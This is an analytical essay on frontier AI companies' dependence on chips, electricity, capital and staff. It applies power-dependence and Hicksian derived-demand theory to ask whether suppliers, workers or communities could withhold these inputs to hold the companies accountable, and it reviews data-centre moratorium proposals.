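# The dependence of large AI companies on energy, chips, capital and workers, and whether it can be used to hold them to account

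## What frontier AI companies buy, and from whom

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To train a model and run it for millions of users, they need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The companies also need money to pay for this compute before it brings in revenue, and people who know how to build the models. Other organisations control much of that supply. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips, utilities connect the data centres to the grid, and insurers and investment funds lend a growing share of the money.

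Some campaigners, workers, investors and policy researchers argue that whoever controls large AI companies' energy, chips, capital or labor could hold the companies accountable by withholding that input or setting conditions on its supply. Accountability here means having to explain decisions to people who can impose consequences. Critics answer that the companies can find the input elsewhere, that the suppliers earn too much from the boom to refuse, or that the pressure would serve the wrong ends. Much of this disagreement depends on what the companies buy, who sells it, how long delivery takes and what happens when it stops.

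### Specialist developers and technology groups

OpenAI and Anthropic are specialist developers whose main business is AI models. They rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Meta are technology groups that had large, profitable advertising businesses before they built frontier models, and they own most of the data centres they use.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates who uses the world's AI chips. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Anthropic's figure of 1.4 GW comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main rival, so it may be unreliable. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but neither uses all of it for frontier models. Roughly half of Google's goes to its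 cloud division, whose customers include other AI companies, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and adverts that people see. These estimates leave it unclear whether Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more compute than OpenAI.

The two kinds of company also trade with each other, and specialists often rent computing capacity from their rivals. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, for example. Meta has begun renting from Google, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave in addition to using the capacity it owns. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, runs the Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

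Specialist developers raise money from outside investors and commit much of it early. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, they often have to buy server capacity before they know how many customers they will have. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its bill for 2025, according to Epoch AI.

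The large technology groups have funded their building largely with cash from their other businesses, though this was truer in 2024 than it is in 2026. Epoch AI found in the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by about 23%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the groups' accounts, reports negative free cash flow (cash from operations less capital spending) at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. All of these groups remain profitable, so any one of them could stop building and still pay its staff and power bills. That would be harder for a specialist developer whose building plans far exceed its profits.

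### One gigawatt, from order to operation

One gigawatt is enough electricity for around a million American homes, and several single data center sites now reach or approach it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a gigawatt of servers at about $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs and sells the chips, gave a figure of $50–60 billion in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), including $15–17 billion for land, power and the building shell. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports, or $5.9 million for each rack of servers, including $3.4 million for computing hardware. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was looking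 ahead to later generations of chips. The estimates also differ partly because of how a gigawatt is defined. Epoch's figure falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. In all three estimates, computing equipment accounts for more than half the cost.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Kiplinger's investor guide to the supply chain also lists AMD, Broadcom and Marvell, and Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Nearly everyone relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the most advanced designs, and TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch firm with more than 90% of the market for the machines that print the smallest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of ordinary computer memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the memory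 industry's shrinkage to three global suppliers has given them unusual power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

A buyer of Nvidia systems pays for design, fabrication and memory together in the price of the finished rack. Chip orders take months and sometimes years to work through, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. That range is rough, but the big buyers' accounts are consistent with it. By Fitzgerald's tally, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, under multiyear agreements for equipment and other supplies. Installation is faster. CoreWeave needed about three months to get from delivery to paid use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

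A data center's building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to Lovely (2026) in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, while the average national wait for power is four years. Epoch AI assumes another 150 days between a finished roof and running servers, unless satellite images show otherwise. Yet the large sites that Epoch tracks take only 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though some of these figures rely on company projections. On-site power probably helps explain how they beat the average wait. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, starts on its own gas-fired generation and connects to the grid later. That project costs $32 billion, covers 875 acres, takes around two years to build and had some 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

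AI companies also need chips and data centres to be financed before they can run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing behind an Anthropic order for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Anthropic leases the racks of chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal and borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo's funds to buy them. Broadcom, which gains from each TPU system that goes into service, has promised to absorb most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Developers such as TeraWulf have separately borrowed about $15.2 billion for the buildings, at five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud firm, rents the space from them and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent.

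Anthropic announced the wider programme in November 2025. The lenders release the chip money in about 16 instalments as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. These loans are close to Epoch's general estimate. They come to less than $34.5 billion a gigawatt for computing equipment and about $10.6 billion a gigawatt for buildings, excluding what the developers put in themselves.

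The last input is the people who use data centres to build models. According to jhallard, the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates a frontier company from an average one, and a top researcher may earn fifty times as much as a good one. Because California has no non-compete agreements, researchers can move to a competitor whenever they like.

### One-off and continuing inputs

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt American data centre at about $8.5 billion. Most of that is the price of servers and buildings, spread over their working lives. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents a year, financing included, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents. Electricity makes up some 7% of the total, or $0.6 billion a year. The model assumes that servers run at 71% of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to their electricity use. That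 comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which the model prices at 8.34 cents each.

A company buys a chip or a building once, so if the supplier refuses the next order, the machines already in place keep working. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres 7 to 40. But the company loses growth, which is a serious loss in this industry. OpenAI roughly tripled its capacity in 2025, so a year without deliveries would have left it at about a third of the size it reached. The machines also wear out or become outdated. If servers last only three years, Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, because the owner has to buy replacements sooner.

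Data centers need a continuous supply of electricity. Diesel generators can cover an outage, but US air-pollution rules effectively limit them to short emergencies. If a site loses power for longer, its owner saves electricity costs at a rate of $0.6 billion a year but still bears most of the other $7.9 billion in annual costs for idle equipment.

AI companies must also pay wages continually, but a work stoppage by researchers would take longer to affect them. A model already in service can keep running without the people who trained it, though their absence would delay the next one. A lender who has paid out a loan in full has little left to withhold until the debt falls due and the company needs to refinance.

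For a specialist developer, compute is also a continuing input. Google pays for a server once, whereas Anthropic pays rent on one for as long as it uses it. Long leases reduce this difference. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years, and Fluidstack's first term at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, runs for ten. But when a lease ends, the renter needs the owner's agreement to continue.

### The scale in 2026

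Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta began 2026 with plans to spend more than $640 billion on buildings and equipment. The total was $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion in October, on Fitzgerald's count: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Much of this money, but not all, is for AI; in the third quarter Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, adds SpaceX, with $88.1 billion for 2026. In the first quarter of the year, investment in data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

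Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund. Their share is much higher in some places. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and those in northern Virginia use about a quarter of their state's. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres alone were drawing about 5 GW in the United States, around 1% of the country's generating capacity, and projected that they would draw 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

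Alphabet had about 204,760 employees in the third quarter of 2026, up 7.7%, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli report on its results. That total includes people who sell advertising, run YouTube and develop self-driving cars, so it is a poor guide to how many people a frontier model needs. A company can also shrink its workforce while some skills remain scarce. Microsoft has offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 employees during the AI boom.

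### Who supplies each input, and who may refuse

A supplier's right to refuse an AI company depends on what it supplies. In the United States, a private seller may usually turn down a new order, within the limits of competition law, but must honour the contracts it has signed. An electric utility normally has a duty to serve customers in its area, though it can make a large one wait or pay for new equipment. Public bodies can refuse projects that need their approval, as Ireland's grid operator did in 2022 with new data centres that could not generate their own power. A government can also press chip makers and grid operators to put favoured developers first, a possibility that jhallard takes seriously.

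The table leaves out many smaller firms, especially around the sites. The AI Now Institute (2026) finds that land developers, private equity firms, utilities and fossil-fuel companies are all profiting there from the building boom. The table's last column gives the general legal position, though particular contracts may differ.

| Input | Main suppliers | Number | Who could lawfully refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
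| Chip design (one-off) | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell; Google and Amazon for their own chips | A handful, with Nvidia dominant | The designer, for new orders; governments, through export licences |
| Chip fabrication (one-off) | TSMC, with machines from ASML | One dominant firm at each step | TSMC or ASML, for new orders; governments, through export licences |
| Memory (one-off) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three | The maker, for new orders; governments, through export licences |
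| Rented compute (continuing) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | About six large ones | The cloud company, for new contracts, at the end of a term or after a breach |
| Site and building (one-off) | Developers such as Crusoe and TeraWulf; builders such as Quanta; equipment makers such as Vertiv and Eaton | Many | Landowners and contractors, before they sign; local and state authorities, through zoning and permits |
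| Electricity (continuing) | The local utility and grid operator; gas suppliers for on-site power | Often one utility per site, many nationally | Utilities, within their duty to serve; regulators and legislatures, through connection rules and permits |
| Capital (continuing while the company expands or refinances) | Shareholders, bond buyers, banks, insurers, and funds such as Apollo and Blackstone | Many | Any investor, for new money; existing lenders, only as the contract allows |
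| Research and engineering staff (continuing) | The employees themselves | Few at the highest level of skill | Any employee, by resigning; groups of employees, by striking within labour law |
| Construction workers (for the length of the project) | Contractors and their workforces | Thousands of workers on a large site | Workers, by quitting or by striking within labour law and their contracts |

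## When dependence gives a supplier power over a buyer

A right to refuse an order gives a supplier little power if the buyer can place the same order elsewhere. A threat to a company's supplies also doesn't always give somebody power over it. A storm that cuts the electricity to a data centre may do as much damage as a utility that disconnects it, but only the utility can demand something in return for supplying power. Vulnerability means exposure to loss if an input stops, whatever the cause. Leverage means the ability to change a company's conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. Sociologists and economists studied how vulnerability becomes leverage long before AI companies existed, and their examples were usually lenders, car makers or plasterers.

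### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that saying X has power is meaningless unless we specify over whom. Someone who dominates one partner may give way to another, so he objected to ranking people or groups by how much power they have. For example, Nvidia sells chips that almost every AI company wants, but it relies on TSMC to make them.

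Emerson located power in dependence. B depends on A more when B cares more about a goal that A can help or hinder, and less when B can reach the goal without A. The cost of going elsewhere counts too, so an alternative at twice the price reduces dependence less than one at the same price. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set the two quantities equal:

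P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Here P is power and D is dependence. Partners usually need something from each other, so there is a second equation with A and B swapped. A's advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. If two partners depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but Emerson thought each could still exert strong control over the other. Google and Anthropic may be close to this position, since Anthropic needs Google's chips and Google earns money from Anthropic as a customer.

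Power in Emerson's sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A asks B to do something B would rather not do. A chip maker that has only ever asked its customers for money may have a good deal of power over their conduct that it has never used. A lack of past concessions is therefore weak evidence that suppliers could not win any.

Emerson also expected unequal relations to change. The weaker side can lose interest in what the stronger side provides, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or combine with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them. An AI company facing a dominant chip designer could train smaller models, design its own chips, offer larger advance orders or buy jointly with its rivals. The supplier may also be the weaker side, as a single employee usually is. An employer can replace one worker more easily than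 all of them, and Emerson used organised labour as his example of combination.

He left it to experiments to determine how the importance of a goal and the lack of alternatives combine. In the two experiments he reported, group members conformed more when they had invested more in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results support the direction of both effects, but conformity in a group differs greatly from a contract for a gigawatt of computing, and the results can't be used to calculate how much a supplier could demand.

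### How companies reduce their dependence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik applied the idea to companies and public bodies. Every organisation needs resources that others control, so outsiders can always influence it to some extent. Managers know this and try to limit this influence. According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik thought managers often care more about stability and survival than short-run profit. That would explain why a car maker might buy an iron mine even though it has no particular talent for mining.

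In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) rank the tactics available to a dependent company by how much freedom it gives up. It gives up the least by finding a second supplier, and more by joining a trade association, forming an alliance or setting up a joint venture. It can also offer a supplier's executive a seat on its board, in the hope that the supplier will care about the company's survival. Merging with the supplier is the most binding step. Pfeffer and Salancik saw three uses for mergers: buying suppliers or distributors secures exchanges the company needs, buying competitors increases its bargaining power, and buying unrelated businesses makes it less dependent on any one partner.

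AI companies already use some of these tactics when they rent from several cloud companies, design their own chips or generate electricity on site. They still depend on other companies to manufacture the chips and supply gas for the generators.

Large organisations can also resist immediate pressure better and have more time to notice a threat and adapt to it, as Pfeffer and Salancik wrote in a passage that Scott and Davis quote. A store of fuel or spare parts likewise gives a company time to adapt. Large companies can turn to the government too. Davis and Cobb describe a Michigan property company that faced an unwelcome out-of-state takeover bid and persuaded the state legislature to pass a law against it, supposedly to save local jobs. An AI company with a large site could make a similar appeal if a local authority refused to cooperate.

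The evidence for the theory is uneven. Early studies found more mergers between industries that traded heavily with each other, as Pfeffer and Salancik expected. But Davis and Cobb point out that these studies compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries need not hold for the firms inside them. The data even seemed to show competitors sharing directors, which American law has prohibited since 1914. The industry categories were probably too broad, grouping drug makers with soap makers. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry and colleagues, 2013) addresses the complaint that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor.

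Later research has at least clarified when a company can escape dependence by merging. Casciaro and Piskorski, whose work Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe, argued that inequality between two firms gives the weaker one a motive to merge, while their joint dependence helps it overcome the stronger one's resistance. A meta-analysis, also called *Resource Dependence Theory*, finds that American guidelines on mergers between competitors pushed companies towards alliances and joint ventures, which regulators watched less closely.

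Some of these ways to escape dependence on a supplier take much longer than others. For example, a company can sign with a second cloud provider much sooner than it can get a new grid connection. A supplier's power over a buyer lasts roughly as long as the buyer's fastest way out takes.

### Why a small bill can give a supplier power

Economists approached the same problem through prices. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall imagined plasterers going on strike while demand for houses stayed the same. Builders would finish fewer houses, and buyers would pay more for each. The most that builders could offer the plasterers would be that higher price minus the cost of everything else in the house.

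Marshall gave four conditions for a large rise in the plasterers' pay. Builders must have no good substitute for them at a moderate price. Buyers must still want the house when its price rises. Plastering must be a small part of the total cost, so even a 50% rise in plasterers' wages adds little to the price. And the other trades must be willing to work for much less when building slows, which leaves more money for plasterers. He also noted that builders could respond by hiring people from outside the trade or putting less plaster in the houses.

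Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and in its mathematical appendix, examined these rules more closely. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple form of his result, for a buyer who can obtain any amount of the other inputs at an unchanged price:

λ = sη + (1 − s)σ

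- λ is the elasticity of demand for the input: the percentage by which purchases of it fall when its price rises by 1%.
- s is the input's share of the total cost of the product, between 0 and 1.
- η is the elasticity of demand for the finished product: the percentage by which sales fall when the product's price rises by 1%.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution: the percentage by which the ratio of this input to the others falls when its price relative to theirs rises by 1%.

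A supplier benefits from a low λ because it can raise its price without losing much business. The two terms correspond to two effects of a 1% rise in the input's price. First, the product's cost rises by s%. Under competition its price rises by the same amount, so sales fall by sη% and the buyer needs less of every input. Second, the input becomes (1 − s)% more expensive relative to the product, so the buyer changes its methods and uses (1 − s)σ% less of the input in each unit of the product.

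Suppose that substitution is difficult (σ = 0.1) and customers are fairly sensitive to price (η = 1.5). These values are illustrations, not measurements of the AI industry. For an input that makes up 2% of costs, λ is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.128. For one that makes up half of costs, λ is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.80. If the price of the small input rises by 10%, the buyer orders only about 1.3% less, and the supplier's revenue grows by nearly 9%. If the price of the large input rises by 10%, the buyer orders about 8% less, and the supplier's revenue grows by less than 2%.

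Hicks showed that a small share helps the supplier, or that it is "important to be unimportant", only if η is greater than σ, meaning that customers can give up the product more easily than its maker can replace the input. If the two values are exchanged, so that σ = 1.5 and η = 0.1, the result reverses. With a 2% share λ is now 1.47, while with a 50% share it remains 0.80. Customers buy almost as much of the product when its price rises, but its maker can easily replace the small input, so the small supplier's orders fall by a larger percentage than its price rises. Peirson (1988) thought that economists' debate over this condition had become very confused, and tried to explain the condition simply in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*.

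Marshall's fourth condition appears in Hicks's full formula, where e is the elasticity of supply of the other inputs:

λ = [σ(η + e) + se(η − σ)] / [η + e − s(η − σ)]

With the first pair of values and e = 1, λ falls from 0.128 to 0.112 for the small input and from 0.80 to 0.53 for the large one. If the suppliers of the other inputs have few other customers, they accept lower prices to keep production going, which benefits the supplier holding out.

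Electricity makes up about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost, which gives a λ of about 0.2 if σ = 0.1, η = 1.5 and everything else is in unlimited supply. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner's costs would rise by about 7%, which is little reason to close. However, the small share also makes it easier for the owner to switch to another supplier, even a more expensive one. An owner who can afford to pay the utility double can also afford to pay double for power from gas turbines.

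Chirinko and Mallick found that Hicks's derivation of the formula wrongly treats cost shares as constant. Cost shares change with prices unless σ equals 1. When σ is only 0.1, an input takes a growing share of costs as its price rises. Chirinko and Mallick also showed that easier substitution does not always make demand more elastic, contrary to Marshall's first condition. The formula is therefore most reliable for small price changes. A complete halt in deliveries is far outside that range, and the buyer's main concern then is how many days it will have to manage without the input.

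### A simple model of a threat

A supplier in a strong position could raise its price. It could also ask for a change in conduct, such as allowing an outside auditor to check a company's safety tests. The following model of such a demand is an illustration with invented numbers, and comes from none of these authors. The "holder" is whoever controls the input. The company gives in if

q · v · (T − S) > C

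- q is the chance, in the company's judgement, that the holder will carry out the threat if the company says no.
- v is the company's loss for each day without the input.
- T is the number of days it needs to find a replacement.
- S is the number of days its stocks will last.
- C is the cost of doing what the holder asks.

The company loses nothing until its stocks run out, then loses v every day until the replacement arrives. Suppose it sees a one-in-four chance of a refusal and would lose $30 million a day. If it needs 110 days to find a replacement and has stocks for 20, its expected loss is 0.25 × $30 million × 90, or $675 million, and it would accept any demand that costs less than that. If it can find a replacement in 40 days, only 20 days of losses remain, and the limit falls to $150 million. The holder's leverage falls by 78% when the replacement time falls by 64%, because the loss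 depends on the gap between the replacement time T and the days of stocks S. The holder has no leverage if the stocks last at least as long as the search for a replacement.

The values would differ by input. For electricity, S is short and v is large. A refusal of new chips slows the company's growth, so the daily loss may start small and rise as its rivals expand. The model also leaves out any extra cost of the replacement, which would increase the holder's leverage. But a company might fear that one concession will invite further demands, and would then include those in C, which would reduce the holder's leverage.

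The buyer must also believe that giving in will help, so the supplier needs a credible promise to keep supplying as well as a credible threat to stop. If the buyer expects a 10% chance of losing the input even after it agrees, agreeing reduces the risk only from 25% to 10%. In the first example, this lowers the limit from $675 million to $405 million (0.15 × $30 million × 90).

If an audit would cost the company $100 million in staff time and delay, the company would agree to it in either of the first two examples. Publishing reports of serious incidents might cost less, unless they exposed valuable secrets or led to lawsuits. An audit would cost more if the auditor could block a release rather than only write a report, so the company would resist it harder.

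A demand to close the business would fail. The company would be certain to lose everything by closing, whereas the supplier's refusal to sell could at worst destroy it, and the company thinks this may never happen. It does better to reject the demand and look for another supplier, even when the threat is frightening. If the business is worth $100 billion and would lose $30 million a day without supplies, a 90-day gap would cost it $2.7 billion, even if the supplier were certain to cut it off. The gap would have to last more than nine years before closing cost less. A demand to stop training larger models falls between closure and smaller demands, since the company could go on selling the models it has.

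Suppliers might still close a company by actually withholding something it cannot replace. They would not need the company's agreement, but closing a company is a different aim from holding it to account, which requires that the company still exist to explain itself.

### The holder's side of the threat

A refusal costs the holder money too. A chip maker loses sales, an employee loses wages and a town may lose tax revenue. These losses can begin on the first day, while the company is still using up its stocks. If the holder can afford to refuse for only 60 days, the company has to last only until day 60, rather than until it has a replacement on day 110. It then faces 40 days of losses instead of 90, and its limit falls from $675 million to $300 million. The company may also doubt that the refusal will happen if it knows the holder is short of money. If that doubt lowers q to 0.1, the limit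 falls to $120 million. A supplier that sells a large part of its output to AI companies is important to them, but it also has more to lose by refusing.

Holders also need to act together when they can replace one another. If one of three memory makers refuses an order and the other two have spare capacity, the company may find a replacement quickly. If all three refuse, it may have to wait for a new factory. Yet each maker would profit by taking the order the others turned down, and competition law may forbid them to agree on a refusal. Emerson distinguishes between a network and a coalition. Three suppliers who separately dislike a customer's conduct are still alternatives to one another, and they become a coalition only when they deal with the customer as one. Workers have positional power when many other tasks stop if they stop work, and they need fewer allies than workers whose absence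 affects only their own jobs.

Unity also makes a group's promises more believable. Hicks (1963), in *The Theory of Industrial Disputes*, observed that employers reach binding agreements more easily with a union whose leaders have more control over the members, and that strikes then become less likely. A loose group of protesters may be able to interrupt supply but unable to guarantee that it will resume, in which case the company gains little by giving in.

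Finally, the holder must be able to check whether the company has done what it agreed to do. According to Jaquette's notes, organisations can avoid a resource provider's demands while appearing to accept them by restricting information, negotiating over what counts as compliance, or playing one provider's demands off against another's. A university that must help poorer students in return for state funding might set up an outreach programme and give it a tiny budget. An AI company that promises to "develop AI responsibly" can also do very little and claim to have complied. A demand to let a named auditor inspect specified test results before each release, with a date for publishing the findings, would be harder to evade. If the holder cannot check, the company only has to appear to comply, and the holder cannot know when to renew the threat.

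### Four tests for a refusal

These arguments suggest four tests for cases in which someone has refused an AI company an input, or threatened to.

1. Replacement time. The company must need longer to replace the input than its stocks will last. The relevant replacement is the fastest one it can afford, which may be another site, a more expensive source or a different technology. A delay of a year at one site may matter little to a company that is building at ten others.

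2. Unity of the holders. Those who could replace each other must refuse together, or one holder must control so much of the supply that the rest cannot fill the gap. They must also be able to resume supply together once the company agrees.

3. Willingness to bear the cost. The holders must be able and willing to accept their own losses for long enough to hurt the company. A refusal that has already lasted for some time is better evidence of this than a petition or a public statement.

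4. A demand that concerns accountability. The holders must ask the company to explain or open its decisions to people who can impose consequences, and must be able to check that it does so. A chip maker that wins a higher price has used its power without making the company accountable. The same is true of a town that wins a quieter cooling system, even though its residents may be entirely satisfied with the result.

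## The case for withholding inputs to make AI companies accountable

People who want to withhold inputs from AI companies tend to begin with politics, not supply chains. They think the usual ways of controlling an industry have failed with this one, and that the companies' need for land, electricity, chips, money and customers gives the public another way. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its pieces fit together like this:

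1. Ordinary regulation is blocked, or too slow to keep up with the technology.
2. Companies drop voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive.
3. The companies cannot keep growing unless outsiders agree to supply what they need.
4. People whose lives the technology affects are entitled to a say in how companies build and use it.

Therefore, those who control an input should supply it only on conditions, and refuse until the companies meet them.

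### How well the premises hold

Most complaints about regulation concern the federal government. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, expects no help from the White House. He thinks members of Congress fear the AI industry's election spending, and that President Trump or the courts would undo any worthwhile law they passed. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, the writer and organiser Astra Taylor says Senator Bernie Sanders has put that spending at $400 million so far in 2026. In his office's March press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders says Congress is far behind in understanding AI and its effects. The AI Now Institute says the federal government has repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

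The complaint is weaker outside Washington. Karpf himself thinks state and local politicians may listen. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted the United States, China, the European Union and Britain among the governments that had adopted frontier AI regulation as policy. But the American rules depended heavily on an executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

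As an example of dropped promises, Taylor says Google and Meta presented themselves as climate champions until AI made them abandon those ideals. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Say No?* why even a sincere promise might fail. A laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer, because its rivals would carry on.

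That reasoning applies best to expensive promises such as a pause. Publishing test results costs much less, so a company has less reason to break a promise to do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a voluntary scheme with some means of enforcement. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house. If rumours spread, the clearing house inspected its members and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed. Statutory regulation later replaced this arrangement.

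The easiest premise to defend is that AI companies depend on outsiders, at least for chips. Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Building sites are much easier to replace, since a developer that one county turns away can apply to others. Withholding chips or sites mainly limits a company's growth.

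The remaining premise is moral. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, Taylor says democracy means that people have a say in the conditions that affect their lives and that the super wealthy don't rule them. She argues that nobody asked the public whether it wanted AI, and that nondisclosure agreements often keep even city councillors from knowing what a developer is planning. Even if she is right, whoever controls an input may not speak for the public. Unlike a county board, which answers to its voters, a memory maker or a lender answers to its owners.

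Withholding is also only one way to influence these companies. An informal list of fifteen, drawn up after a day's thought and without comparing their effectiveness, includes taking a job at a company, building safety tools for it, suing it, setting industry standards and persuading its staff. About a third involve something a company needs from others, such as investment, supplies, customers, recruits or insurance. Unlike persuasion, withholding can work on a company that isn't willing to listen. The two can also help each other. Employees who already favour caution have a stronger case to make to their managers when outsiders are threatening to withhold something.

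### Refusal from below

Taylor and Saul Levin, an environmental organiser from Michigan, made the case for local refusal in a 2026 Guardian article. They were answering Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability who had called a moratorium on data centres a strategic blunder for the left and wanted democratic governance of AI instead. Taylor likes Buck's aim, but replies that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". She thinks data centres provide that leverage because a distant industry needs something from the ordinary places where it builds them. The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* points out that most people can't give up work and family to protest every day in Washington or Silicon Valley, but they can go to a zoning meeting in their own town.

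Taylor calls data centres "local chokepoints". No single town can interrupt the whole supply chain, so they aren't strictly chokepoints, but her argument doesn't require them to be. Some critics compare the local fights to whack-a-mole, because a developer driven out of one place turns up in another. Taylor and Levin answer that the fights bring together people who would otherwise never have met. Taylor is in a group chat with opponents of data centres from 45 states, and says people in the movement often discover they voted differently but object to the same thing. She hopes pressure from the movement will lead the Democratic Party to propose regulation, a jobs guarantee and a rule tying AI to green energy.

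This makes the strategy hard to judge by counting cancelled projects. If a developer moves a data centre 20 miles away, the campaign has failed to stop it but may still have gained several hundred members. The political gains also take longer and are less certain than a refused permit, and a company has no reason to make concessions to a movement merely because it is growing.

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* similarly argues for a moratorium, a legal halt to approvals or construction. It says the moratorium "isn't the end goal" but is the only leverage available for winning democratic control over AI. When the article was published, campaigners had proposed statewide moratoria in at least twelve states, and dozens of cities, towns and counties had enacted their own, with varying results.

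The most exact terms for ending a halt are in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill that Sanders introduced. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. Building could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
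- workers and the public share the wealth that AI creates, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data centre.

The review before release is the clearest demand for accountability, because a company would have to satisfy an official who could keep its product off the market. Requiring community approval would similarly let a community block a building. The other conditions mostly concern who gains and who pays.

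No company could end this moratorium by behaving well, because only Congress can meet the conditions. But the moratorium would stop companies from building during a deadlock in Congress, which they can do now, so they would have a reason to lobby for an AI law instead of against one. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad.

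If Congress is unable to pass AI laws, as the argument assumes, it is also unlikely to pass a moratorium on AI data centers, which is the argument's first step. The Associated Press thought the moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). State and local moratoria avoid this problem, but they leave developers free to build elsewhere.

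The AI Now Institute wants a national moratorium mainly because developers can move a project when one place opposes it. Its policy toolkit gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. A national halt would give states, local governments and utility commissions time to write their own protections, and the institute wants a guarantee that federal law won't override them. It would also attach conditions to federal investment in AI and keep private data centres off federal land. If Congress won't do the latter, the institute wants data centres on federal land to be publicly owned, run on renewable power at every hour and report monthly.

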